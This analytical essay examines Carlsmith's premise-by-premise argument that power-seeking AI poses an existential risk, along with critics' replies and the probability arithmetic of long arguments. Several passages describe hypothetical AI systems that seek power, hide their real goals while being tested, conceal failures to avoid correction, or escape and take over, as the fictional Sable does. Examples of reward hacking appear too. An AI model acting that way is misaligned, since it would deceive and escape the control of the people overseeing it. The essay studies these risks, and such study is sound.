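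Defenders of analogies reply that nobody can explain anything new without them. Even saying that AI runs on computer chips makes listeners think of the computers they know, and some will wrongly infer that a programmer wrote every rule the system follows. If writers avoided comparisons to Hiroshima and smallpox, readers would just use whatever comparison came to mind first. Defenders therefore recommend saying exactly which feature carries over. COVID-19 can illustrate why it is risky to wait until exponential growth is obvious, and uranium enrichment can illustrate why a society might not want hobbyists experimenting freely with every technology.

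I think this reply is right about teaching, but it doesn't show that an analogy shortens the argument. An analogy limited to one feature explains the claim, but listeners can still ask why AI should be grouped with uranium enrichment rather than with programming languages, where hobbyists do no harm. Answering that requires facts about AI.

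## The premises of the AI case and how they depend on each other

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out one by one the claims about AI that the case for catastrophe needs. Joseph Carlsmith is a philosopher who wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Five years later one of his critics, the philosopher David Thorstad, still took it as a leading statement of the argument. In plain words, its premises about the years up to 2070 are:

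1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans using a realistic picture of the world.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
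4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith calls these machines APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A strategically aware system can predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if people tried to switch it off, about as well as a person can, and it uses those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but doesn't model anything beyond the board.

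Every premise after the first assumes the earlier ones. Carlsmith writes this with a vertical bar, so "4 | (1)–(3)" means premise 4 given that premises 1 to 3 are true. Someone who objects to premise 4 because nobody would want to build such a machine is rejecting premise 2, and may still accept premise 4.

### Whether anyone builds planning systems

Carlsmith spends little time on premise 1. His main reason for accepting it is that human brains have limits that computers don't share. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles in that time, and a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull. For the timing, he relies largely on his colleagues' forecasts. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a stronger version of the premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*,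 a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) reports their argument that some companies openly plan to build superintelligence, that automated research could speed them up, and that no law of physics rules superintelligence out.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole view of AI behind this case. They expect AI to change society over decades and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that hopeful and fearful visions of AI both treat it as "akin to a separate species". That description fits Carlsmith's view, since he later wrote that people are learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species".

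Most of this criticism does not refute premise 1. The premise only requires a system to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, not to be superintelligent, and a slow change over several decades could still be complete by 2070. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual early effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism weakens premise 2 more. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, with supervising AI becoming a growing share of human work. Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, gives a reason why buyers might prefer this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house but never looks for strange new routes to tidiness or tries to improve itself.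 Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means, and a machine that zealously pursued a slightly wrong goal would be a bad purchase for the same reason.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires, and cites self-driving cars, which work without much understanding of what is going on. But he expects planning to be too useful to leave out, since running a business or a campaign means choosing actions for their likely effects. He also thinks harmless parts can add up to a planner. One program might propose plans for a company, another predict their earnings, a third check that they are legal and a fourth divide them into tasks. Together they would form a system that maximises earnings, even though no single program has that goal. A person could check the programs'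 work until competition made human review too slow to keep.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is enough without alignment. Kraus notes that by the end of 2025, businesses were already trying to build agents that act more autonomously. This supports Carlsmith's view that people want machines that plan, but it doesn't resolve Grace's doubts about how single-mindedly those machines will pursue their goals.

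### Whether the systems have the wrong goals

Premise 3 is that safe AI systems would be harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use. It is easy to mistake for the simpler claim that alignment is hard. Even if alignment is hard, the premise would be false if safe and unsafe systems were equally hard to build, or if the unsafe ones misbehaved so openly that nobody wanted them.

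Carlsmith gives two ways for a system to end up with the wrong goal. The first is that developers usually reward something they can measure, which only approximates what they want. A system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The second is that a system can learn the wrong goal even when the measure is perfect. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, the system may learn to look for green arrows, and its makers won't notice until they try a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Wrong goals may also be hard to detect because a strategically aware system may know when people are testing it and may behave well until they have finished.

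Critics reply that modern AI learns what people want rather well. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because a future that reflected all of them except boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose is ruined too, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. She thinks a person writing down human values from memory might miss one, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but developers no longer have to work from memory.

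Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tested a famous example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that goal. It listed sensible strategies, and when he suggested giving people tumours, it refused and gave good moral reasons.

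Carlsmith anticipated this reply. He expects capable systems to understand what people want, because understanding makes them more useful, but says the hard part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. A system that only pretended to do so would have given the same answer as GPT-4o. The comparison with faces has a similar weakness, since an image generator has nothing to gain by drawing good faces now and bad ones later. Grace accepts that if training can produce a system that hides its real goals, those goals could be almost anything. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often training produces such systems, which is an experimental question.

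Kraus treats the difficulty of alignment as the first of the three unsettled questions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Engineers could also use AI to help with alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is good enough to help and safe enough to use. Neither side has evidence that would settle the disagreement.

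### Whether they seek power

Premise 4 needs people to use misaligned systems, and it needs those systems to seek power.

Carlsmith argues that the dangerous AI systems are the ones that work well, so people would have strong reasons to use them. He considers the objection that nobody would use a dangerous system, just as people would stop flying if planes often fell out of the sky and would not buy a cleaning robot that killed cats. He answers it with a thought experiment in which scientists engineer chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees would take power if that got them more food, and everyone may know it. But in a pandemic it would be very hard to leave them in the laboratory, and politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to those that accepted it.

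The reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for most goals, so we should expect a system that plans well to seek them. OpenAI saw a rudimentary version when it trained two teams of AI systems to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them.

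Thorstad argues that this reasoning conflates claims of very different strength. Power would help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and still less that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Authors often state only the weakest claim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, says that more power and resources would improve an AI's chances of achieving almost any goal it might have. Thorstad agrees that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

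Grace also objects that gaining power can take too much effort to be worthwhile. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help, but it would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. Carlsmith replies that people's restraint depends on their circumstances. Hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, and a very capable machine might be able to gain power that easily.

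The cheque is a better answer to Grace than to Thorstad, whose example already assumes that the robbery would succeed and that his scruples stop him. Whether an AI system has scruples depends on how its training turned out, so pressing Thorstad's objection leads back to premise 3. Thorstad may also be asking for more than the argument needs, because Carlsmith's premise 5 concerns the total power that many systems gain, and none of them has to aim at ruling the world.

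Thorstad wrote in June 2026 that no known case of a trained system acquiring the wrong goal came close to what the argument requires. That summer, AI agents broke into outside companies' computers during security tests. These cases came closer, but were still far from catastrophic.

### Whether they succeed

Carlsmith equates a trillion dollars of damage with about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he doesn't think AI power-seeking on that scale would necessarily grow into the disempowerment of everyone. He doesn't assume that one machine takes over the world, or that AI suddenly improves itself. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them, even though no single human rules the world. If most of the strongest systems were seeking power against people's wishes, and those systems drove most of the economy and its research, he thinks the human position would be tenuous.

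Grace doubts that intelligence brings so much power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas, because he inherits what millions of other people worked out. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann on the staff, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. But Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down and at working together. Her argument therefore weakens the case for a sudden takeover by a few machines more than the case for a slow takeover by many.

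Kraus's other two questions are whether a misaligned AI would succeed and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable copies itself, starts a plague and takes over. Kraus points out that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable gets past, by guarding the model better, tightening security at biology laboratories or having cheaper AI systems monitor it. Kraus also finds it implausible that the makers of an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would do no real safety testing, in a world with no meaningful AI regulation.

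Early failures might also frighten people into acting in time. Carlsmith expects a good number of these "warning shots" but gives reasons not to rely on them. A more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. People can also recognise a problem without solving it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem.

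Premise 6 depends on what "existential catastrophe" means. If the term covers any permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, as it does here, premise 6 is true by definition. Carlsmith defines it roughly as an event that drastically reduces how good the future could be, so someone could object that the machines might create a wonderful future. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to hope for this on the grounds that all sufficiently intelligent beings come to want what is right. An AI built to lose at chess would not discover that it ought to win as it became more intelligent. He accepts that people may one day decide to share power with AI, but wants them to do so deliberately.

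### What depends on what

An argument that uses instrumental convergence must first establish that AI systems will make plans in pursuit of goals, because the premise applies only to goal-directed systems. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers wanted it to serve town B as well. It has the wrong goal and could do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity unless it also makes plans to keep people from correcting it. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't goal-directed in his sense either, unless it chooses the plan to serve some objective of its own.

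Similarly, the difficulty of alignment matters only if someone uses the systems. If everyone recognised the danger and kept misaligned systems off, premise 3 could be true and no catastrophe would follow. The exception is a system that breaks out while its makers are still testing it, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment.

The six premises also share some of their support. Thorstad observes that authors use instrumental convergence to defend both the difficulty of alignment and the expectation of power-seeking. It also supports premise 5, because a system that aims to stay in use has a reason to hide its failures, which would reduce the number of warning shots. Convincing a listener of instrumental convergence therefore helps establish three premises. A listener who rejects it may raise objections about training, motives and why nobody would notice, which sound unrelated but have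 the same source.

Someone who already expects superintelligence doesn't need to hear premise 1. Premise 2 can usually be left out too, but a listener who expects a superintelligence that only answers questions would still need a reason to think people will build one that acts. The argument for premise 5 gets shorter, because many of Grace's doubts concern machines only somewhat better than people. Those doubts have less force against a machine that is far better at almost every task that matters, though it might still lack money, legal rights and anyone's trust.

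An argument for this audience still needs premises 3 and 4, because expecting a very capable machine is no reason to think it will have the wrong goals. Many people expect superintelligence and look forward to it. Kraus's review spends little time disputing that superintelligence is possible, but it still leaves three questions unsettled, all about what follows.

Carlsmith's later three-paragraph summary of the case keeps the first five premises in some form but leaves out the explanation of why a machine would seek power. A reader who doesn't know that explanation is likely to ask for it straight away.

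### Means, motive and actors

Anyone can count the nuclear warheads, read the doctrines for using them and name the nine states that have them. Listeners also understand the motives from ordinary life, since governments act from fear, revenge and ambition much as people do. A nuclear war doesn't need a motive, because it could begin with a false alarm. In Carlsmith's argument, the means is a machine more capable than the ones people know, the motive has to be derived from instrumental convergence, and many listeners doubt that the machine can act at all. Even an accident requires a motive in his argument, because the accidents he is concerned with involve AI systems that try to spread. Nuclear contamination, he writes, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

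The nuclear case also needs all its premises to be true, but people can check one without first settling another. For example, they can check the number of warheads without settling how likely a launch is. Nobody can fully observe how APS systems behave until someone builds them. Until then, a listener has to imagine that the earlier premises are true in order to consider each later one, and a listener who accepts them only for the sake of argument tends to keep doubting them while judging the rest.

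People's experience of AI may even make the argument less convincing to them. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which don't copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink humanity. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, while AI so far descends mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. The fact that current chatbots are fairly harmless proves little about future systems, but it is evidence to someone who uses one every day, so anyone making the argument has to explain why it may not carry over.

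### When listeners supply the everyday meaning

A speaker can leave a word unexplained only if the listener already understands it correctly. Several words in the AI argument look familiar but are used in senses that have no everyday equivalent.

"Want" is the most troublesome word. Yudkowsky and Soares explain what they mean by it with the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. People can predict its moves by saying that it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything. But a listener who hears that an AI may want to survive will naturally reply that machines have no feelings, so they can't want anything. A listener can also take "goal" too weakly. A thermostat has a goal in some sense and is harmless, so worrying about an AI's goals seems silly. Grace describes a range from the thermostat to a machine that would upgrade the house, buy research and build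 a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The argument needs systems fairly far along this range, and the word "goal" doesn't specify how far.

The word "programming" also misleads, because it suggests that people wrote the AI's goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow their systems. Engineers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and as Kraus puts it, nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviour they produce. The maze-solving system contains no line that reads "find the green arrow", and developers can't open a file to delete a bad goal or add a rule against hurting people. A listener who pictures ordinary software will think the problem is carelessness and wonder why the companies don't hire better programmers.

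Using a familiar picture of a machine to avoid explaining training can also backfire. In Russell's cancer example, the AI follows an instruction literally, like a genie. This picture helped when people imagined typing goals into a computer. But anyone can now repeat Thorstad's experiment, see that the chatbot understands what people mean, and conclude that the problem has gone away.

Carlsmith calls a system misaligned if it competently pursues something its makers didn't intend. He compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is like the first employee, and isn't misaligned. Making a misaligned system more competent makes its misbehavior harder to detect, just as a more competent thief is better at hiding theft. A reader who takes "misaligned" to mean "faulty" will miss this and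 expect the system to get better with more work, as software usually does.

The word "power" brings to mind greed or political ambition, which seem out of place in a machine. Carlsmith suggests that "options" might mislead people less, since a planner with more options is more likely to have a good one. The hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game had no ambition, but they kept the ramps away from the seekers because that helped them stay hidden.

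### How short the list of premises can get

The number of premises depends partly on the writer. Carlsmith's three-premise version leaves out incentives and merges the last three premises into one, but he warns that a short list can hide how many things have to be true. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adds preconditions, such as that some systems will detect whether they are in training or in use.

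Grace's summary of the case leaves out premises that the argument needs. It has three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, the goals will probably be bad, and systems with bad goals will probably take control of the future. Grace then replaces AI with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do things no individual can, so by the same reasoning they should already have ended human control of the world. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace answers that the argument then has to include those differences. It therefore depends on a point that Carlsmith had put in a footnote, where he wrote that corporations remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a fully non-human organisation would not be.

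With the overlaps removed, four claims seem impossible to drop for a newcomer:

1. People will build and use machines that plan in the real world and are not limited by human abilities.
2. Some of those machines will have goals that nobody intended.
3. They will seek power in order to achieve them.
4. People will fail to stop them.

The minimal form of the nuclear case also has four premises. Because the premises of the AI case depend on each other, a speaker can't skip the middle ones, and an objection to one often leads back to another. This dependence doesn't explain why the argument fills a long report, because the four premises fit in a few lines.

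The rest of the length comes from making the claims believable. Carlsmith discusses his premises for about 40 pages. Around six of these define terms, most of which would be unnecessary if "goal" and "misaligned" already had the right everyday meanings. Alignment takes up 16 pages, including three of the six on definitions, while the possibility of building the systems takes up only about four, mainly because he leaves the forecasting to other reports. The alignment discussion is long because he has to consider whether each way of controlling a machine's goals, abilities and surroundings would still work on machines that did not exist when he was writing.

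## Does a longer argument make its conclusion less likely?

Carlsmith needed about 40 pages to defend his premises, and some readers treat such length as a reason for doubt. Logan Zoellner, who puts the risk at 2–20%, asks in his forum post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* for an argument of one or two sentences, with claims that are self-evident or backed by evidence. He reasons that a longer argument is more likely to contain a mistake because more details must be true.

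Zoellner's model of a good argument is about nuclear power. He disputes the expert view that nuclear power costs more than solar, because regulators require nuclear plants to be "as safe as possible" and impose no such rule on other sources. This argument is short, but it too has several conditions, which he leaves out. A listener also has to accept that the rule explains most of the cost, and that nuclear plants would undercut solar without it. Zoellner partly concedes this when he suggests asking how much of the cost comes from regulation.

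One reader replied that the length of an argument depends largely on which premises the two sides share, so explaining it to a newcomer takes many more sentences than explaining it to a specialist. The reader also pointed out that many details only specify which argument the speaker is making, and the conclusion can still be true if they are wrong. The reader then offered a short version: AI will not have values friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give it any particular values and most of the people building it don't see this as a real problem. Another commenter objected that this skipped 99% of the argument, including whether AI systems will be driven by values at all. This commenter thought Zoellner was right to be unconvinced, but for the wrong reason. The likelihood of the conclusion depends on how many premises it needs, including unstated ones, and how probable each one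 is.

Argumentation theorists distinguish linked premises, which combine into a single reason for a conclusion, from convergent premises, which are separate reasons for it. *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2006) doubts that the distinction is real, but grants that the intuition is easy to grasp. The intuition is enough to see how an added premise affects probability. A linked premise lowers the probability that the argument succeeds, unless the premise is certain, while a convergent one raises it. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, lists advantages that would let an AI scientist quickly outperform people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that any one of them would be enough. Cutting half the list would shorten the text but weaken the claim.

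### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith put a probability on each of his six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Zoellner's worry is partly sound. None of the six numbers is below 40%, but their product is about 5%. Six premises at 90% each give only 53%, so a reader who finds every premise very likely should still think the conclusion only about as likely as not. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, a reader would need to be about 98% sure of each premise.

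In May 2022, a year after making the report public, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had always been unsure of the first figure. His low and high guesses for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

He invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own numbers. If premise 1, that people will be able to build such systems, were certain, his 5% would become 8%. If the incentives in premise 2 were certain too, it would be 10%. Evidence that establishes a premise therefore makes the conclusion more probable and the argument shorter, because nobody has to argue for that premise any more.

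Zoellner did a similar calculation to dismiss another commenter's ten-point argument. He pointed out that ten steps, each 75% likely, have only about a 6% chance of all being true, which he called completely ignorable. The commenter answered that some of the points were alternatives, so they did not all have to be true. If so, Zoellner should not have multiplied all ten probabilities together.

### When the premises depend on each other

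A train from London to Edinburgh might have to pass through Peterborough, York, Darlington and Newcastle. Listing the stations doesn't make the train less likely to arrive, because a train that has reached Newcastle has almost certainly come through the others. The correct rule for three steps is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

and it holds whether or not the steps depend on each other. The mistake is to replace the later terms with P(B) and P(C), the probabilities before anyone knows how the earlier steps turned out.

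The mistake can be large. Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states. In one, AI systems are hard to control and institutions respond badly, and each of six steps towards catastrophe has a probability of 0.95. In the other, the problem is easier and each step has a probability of 0.35. The average for each step is 0.65, and six of those multiplied together give 7.5%. But the true probability is

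$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95^6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.35^6) \approx 0.37$$

or about 37%, nearly five times as much. Almost all of it comes from the bad state, where the steps tend to happen together.

Someone who correctly estimates the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones happened, gets the right answer without knowing about the two states. The first step still has a probability of 65%. If it happens, the world is more likely to be in the bad state, so the probability of the second step rises to 79%. The probabilities of the next four steps are 88%, 92%, 94% and 95%, and the product of all six is 37%.

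Carlsmith's estimates are conditional in this way, so in principle they avoid the error. But he warns that people may find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true and to revise their beliefs enough. A reader who considers premise 4 very unlikely has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then judge premise 5 as someone living there would.

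Dependence between premises can also lower the total. A trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments, which might make them more likely to stop the problem from growing. A careful estimate of premise 5 has to include that reaction as well as the evidence that the systems are hard to control.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) uses this forecast as its main example of a bad way to reason. Trump had by then passed four of the stages, so Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

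Yudkowsky finds three errors in forecasts of this kind. Forecasters condition the later stages on the earlier ones too weakly or not at all. They forget that an event can happen in other ways, so some of the listed stages aren't necessary. And because people avoid giving extreme probabilities, listing enough stages can push the probability of almost anything towards zero. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

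He also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he knew of no other way for cryonics to work that was likely enough to matter. He also had little reason to want a low estimate, since he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the overall probability had passed a threshold he had set in advance. Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row and to learn enough from them.

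Kaufman defended the method itself with the example of businesses that predict how many people will become customers. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply those shares, which he says works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure the shares on earlier customers, whereas nobody has observed a civilisation building superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of each step.

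Other readers objected to the name. One wrote that calling the method a fallacy makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding any mistake in it. Another, who had taken part in a forecasting competition called the Good Judgment Project, remembered the best forecasters multiplying the probabilities of stages all the time. Silver's one failed forecast is weak evidence against the method, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The errors Yudkowsky describes are real, but a critic has to show that a particular estimate contains one of them.

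Carlsmith's argument has had a test of this sort. The forecasting company Good Judgment gave the report to its superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
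| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly everyone loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' median probability for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their median answers in the table. This does not prove that they contradicted themselves, because the medians for different premises may come from different people and need not multiply to the median for all six.

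They also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI when asked directly, but this is only limited evidence that the six steps had pushed their estimates down. The direct question covered the period to 2200 instead of 2070, and it assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, which they thought only 40% likely. Multiplying 6% by 40% gives 2.4%, which is much closer to their six-step estimate and still covers 130 more years.

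A reluctance to give extreme numbers doesn't explain their low total. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and most of the difference comes from the 5% they gave premise 5, which is far from 50%. They may not have fully imagined a world in which premise 4 had come true, or they may think people would recover. Their 40% for premise 6 partly reflects its wording. If premise 6 is true by definition, as it is here, the product rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

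### Many ways to fail

Nate Soares thinks lists like Carlsmith's get the problem backwards, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that to avoid ruin, the world has to leave some careful organisation enough time, researchers have to solve alignment, and the organisation has to recognise a real solution under pressure and keep its technology from leaking. A failure at any of these points could be enough for ruin.

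Every conjunctive argument for a conclusion is also a disjunctive argument against it. If a catastrophe requires six premises to be true, any one of them being false is enough to prevent that catastrophe. Carlsmith rewrote his own argument as six ways to avoid catastrophe and got the same probabilities. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so this was a weak test of whether the framing biases people.

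Soares and Carlsmith's underlying disagreement is about how much has to go right. Suppose researchers find a good way to align AI. In Carlsmith's list, that could make premise 3 false, and the argument would fail. In Soares's, an organisation could still fail to tell the good method from a bad one, or lose a race to a rival that doesn't use it. *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith's framing is about whether people will avoid a catastrophe, when it should be about whether they will reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. That state has to last, so reaching it takes more than avoiding disaster until 2070.

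*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Most of the paper then examines four ways humanity could survive. Technical obstacles might stop AI from becoming that powerful, people might ban the research, the systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the total risk is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is 66%. The two premises are easy to state, but defending the second to a sceptic soon requires a list of further claims.

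Soares anticipated the objection that he had committed the fallacy Yudkowsky described, but in reverse, by making survival look unlikely with a long list of requirements. He accepts that the requirements are correlated, which makes survival more likely than the product of their separate chances. The two-state example shows how much this matters. If six things have to go right, each with a probability of 0.95 in a competent world and 0.35 in an incompetent one, and the two worlds are equally likely, humanity's chance of survival is 37%, rather than the 7.5% we would get by multiplying the six separate chances.

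Soares doesn't think the two worlds are equally likely. He cites the American government's early handling of COVID-19, including restrictions on private testing, as evidence that the world is badly run and that a warning would not change this. If the competent world has only a 10% chance, survival falls back to about 7.5%, which is consistent with his estimate. Most of the items on his list then depend on a single question, whether humanity will be much more competent about AI than it usually is. Somebody who thinks it will be can reject his figure without disputing each item.

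His list also leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A commenter called titotal objected that Soares takes this for granted without stating it. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is far from the limit. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. That is impressive evidence about Go, but weaker evidence about a conflict with humanity, because the program had a perfect copy of the rules and could play millions of games. If a rogue AI had a 50% chance of winning, the risk of misaligned AI taking power could not exceed 50%, however many ways alignment could fail.

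Disjunctive arguments can mislead for the same reason as conjunctive ones. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to an event produces a large error in the total. If ten routes exclude each other and each has a true probability of 2%, someone who guesses 5% for each gets a total of 50% instead of 20%. The post adds that people seldom do this sum openly and instead just say that the case is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

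A commenter in Zoellner's thread argued that AI could cause a mass extinction in dozens of independent ways, and that if each has a chance of around 10%, at least one is more than 99% likely to happen. That would take at least 44 ways, and they would have to be truly independent. Zoellner replied that he could equally list dozens of ways in which AI might prevent a mass extinction. The commenter answered that medicine has a thousand cures as well as a thousand ways to die, and everyone still dies. This comparison holds only if the ways of preventing extinction also eventually fail, and nobody knows whether they will.

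### Routes without a sudden takeover

Three independent routes to catastrophe with a probability of 5% each give a total of

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$$

If an argument covers one route with four premises, each with a conditional probability of about 47%, its conclusion has a probability of 5%. If it covers three such routes, each with four premises of its own, it has twelve premises and its conclusion has a probability of 14%. The longer argument's conclusion is almost three times as probable because it requires only the four premises of any one route to be true, not all twelve.

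Carlsmith's 5% covers only misaligned power-seeking, not catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Even for misaligned power-seeking it is a minimum, because it excludes cases where someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity or a system escapes before anyone decides to use it. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill everyone by who intends it: a state, another institution, an individual, an AI system or nobody. The five cases cover every possibility, so surviving means preventing all five, which the paper calls a tautology. The taxonomy doesn't show how likely each case is, but it does show that a story about a rebellious machine covers only one of the five.

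An AI doesn't need a motive for people to misuse it. A commenter in Zoellner's thread gave the example of a person who uses a narrow AI system to design a virus. The system might work exactly as its makers intended. Most listeners already accept that some people want to do great harm, so the speaker can leave out instrumental convergence and any discussion of the AI's goals. But the speaker still has to explain how a pandemic could lead to extinction, which makes the argument longer again.

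A few people could also use AI to seize power. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. AI systems that did their work and always obeyed would remove that check. To cause an existential catastrophe, the group would have to keep control permanently. No regime has done that, but rulers who don't depend on human supporters would avoid one common cause of collapse. Unlike Carlsmith's route, this one needs alignment to succeed, in the narrow sense that the systems do what their owners want. Progress on alignment could therefore lower the risk of a takeover by AI but leave the risk of a takeover by people unchanged, or even raise it.

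Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a coup. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the idea in a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. When companies and states replace people with AI to keep up with competitors, they weaken that dependence, even if none of them wants people to lose control. As people's work matters less, they also lose some of the influence they would need to change course.

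A commenter in Zoellner's thread made a similar argument, that nations have to look after people because nations are made of people, and that AI will loosen this constraint. Zoellner objected that slavery and genocide have been common throughout history, so dependence on people can't have protected them very well. He has a point about the past, but rulers who don't need people's labour would have even less reason to treat them well than rulers who did. Zoellner also suggested that people could check an AI system's plans before acting on them. The commenter feared that a country that stopped to check would lose to one that didn't.

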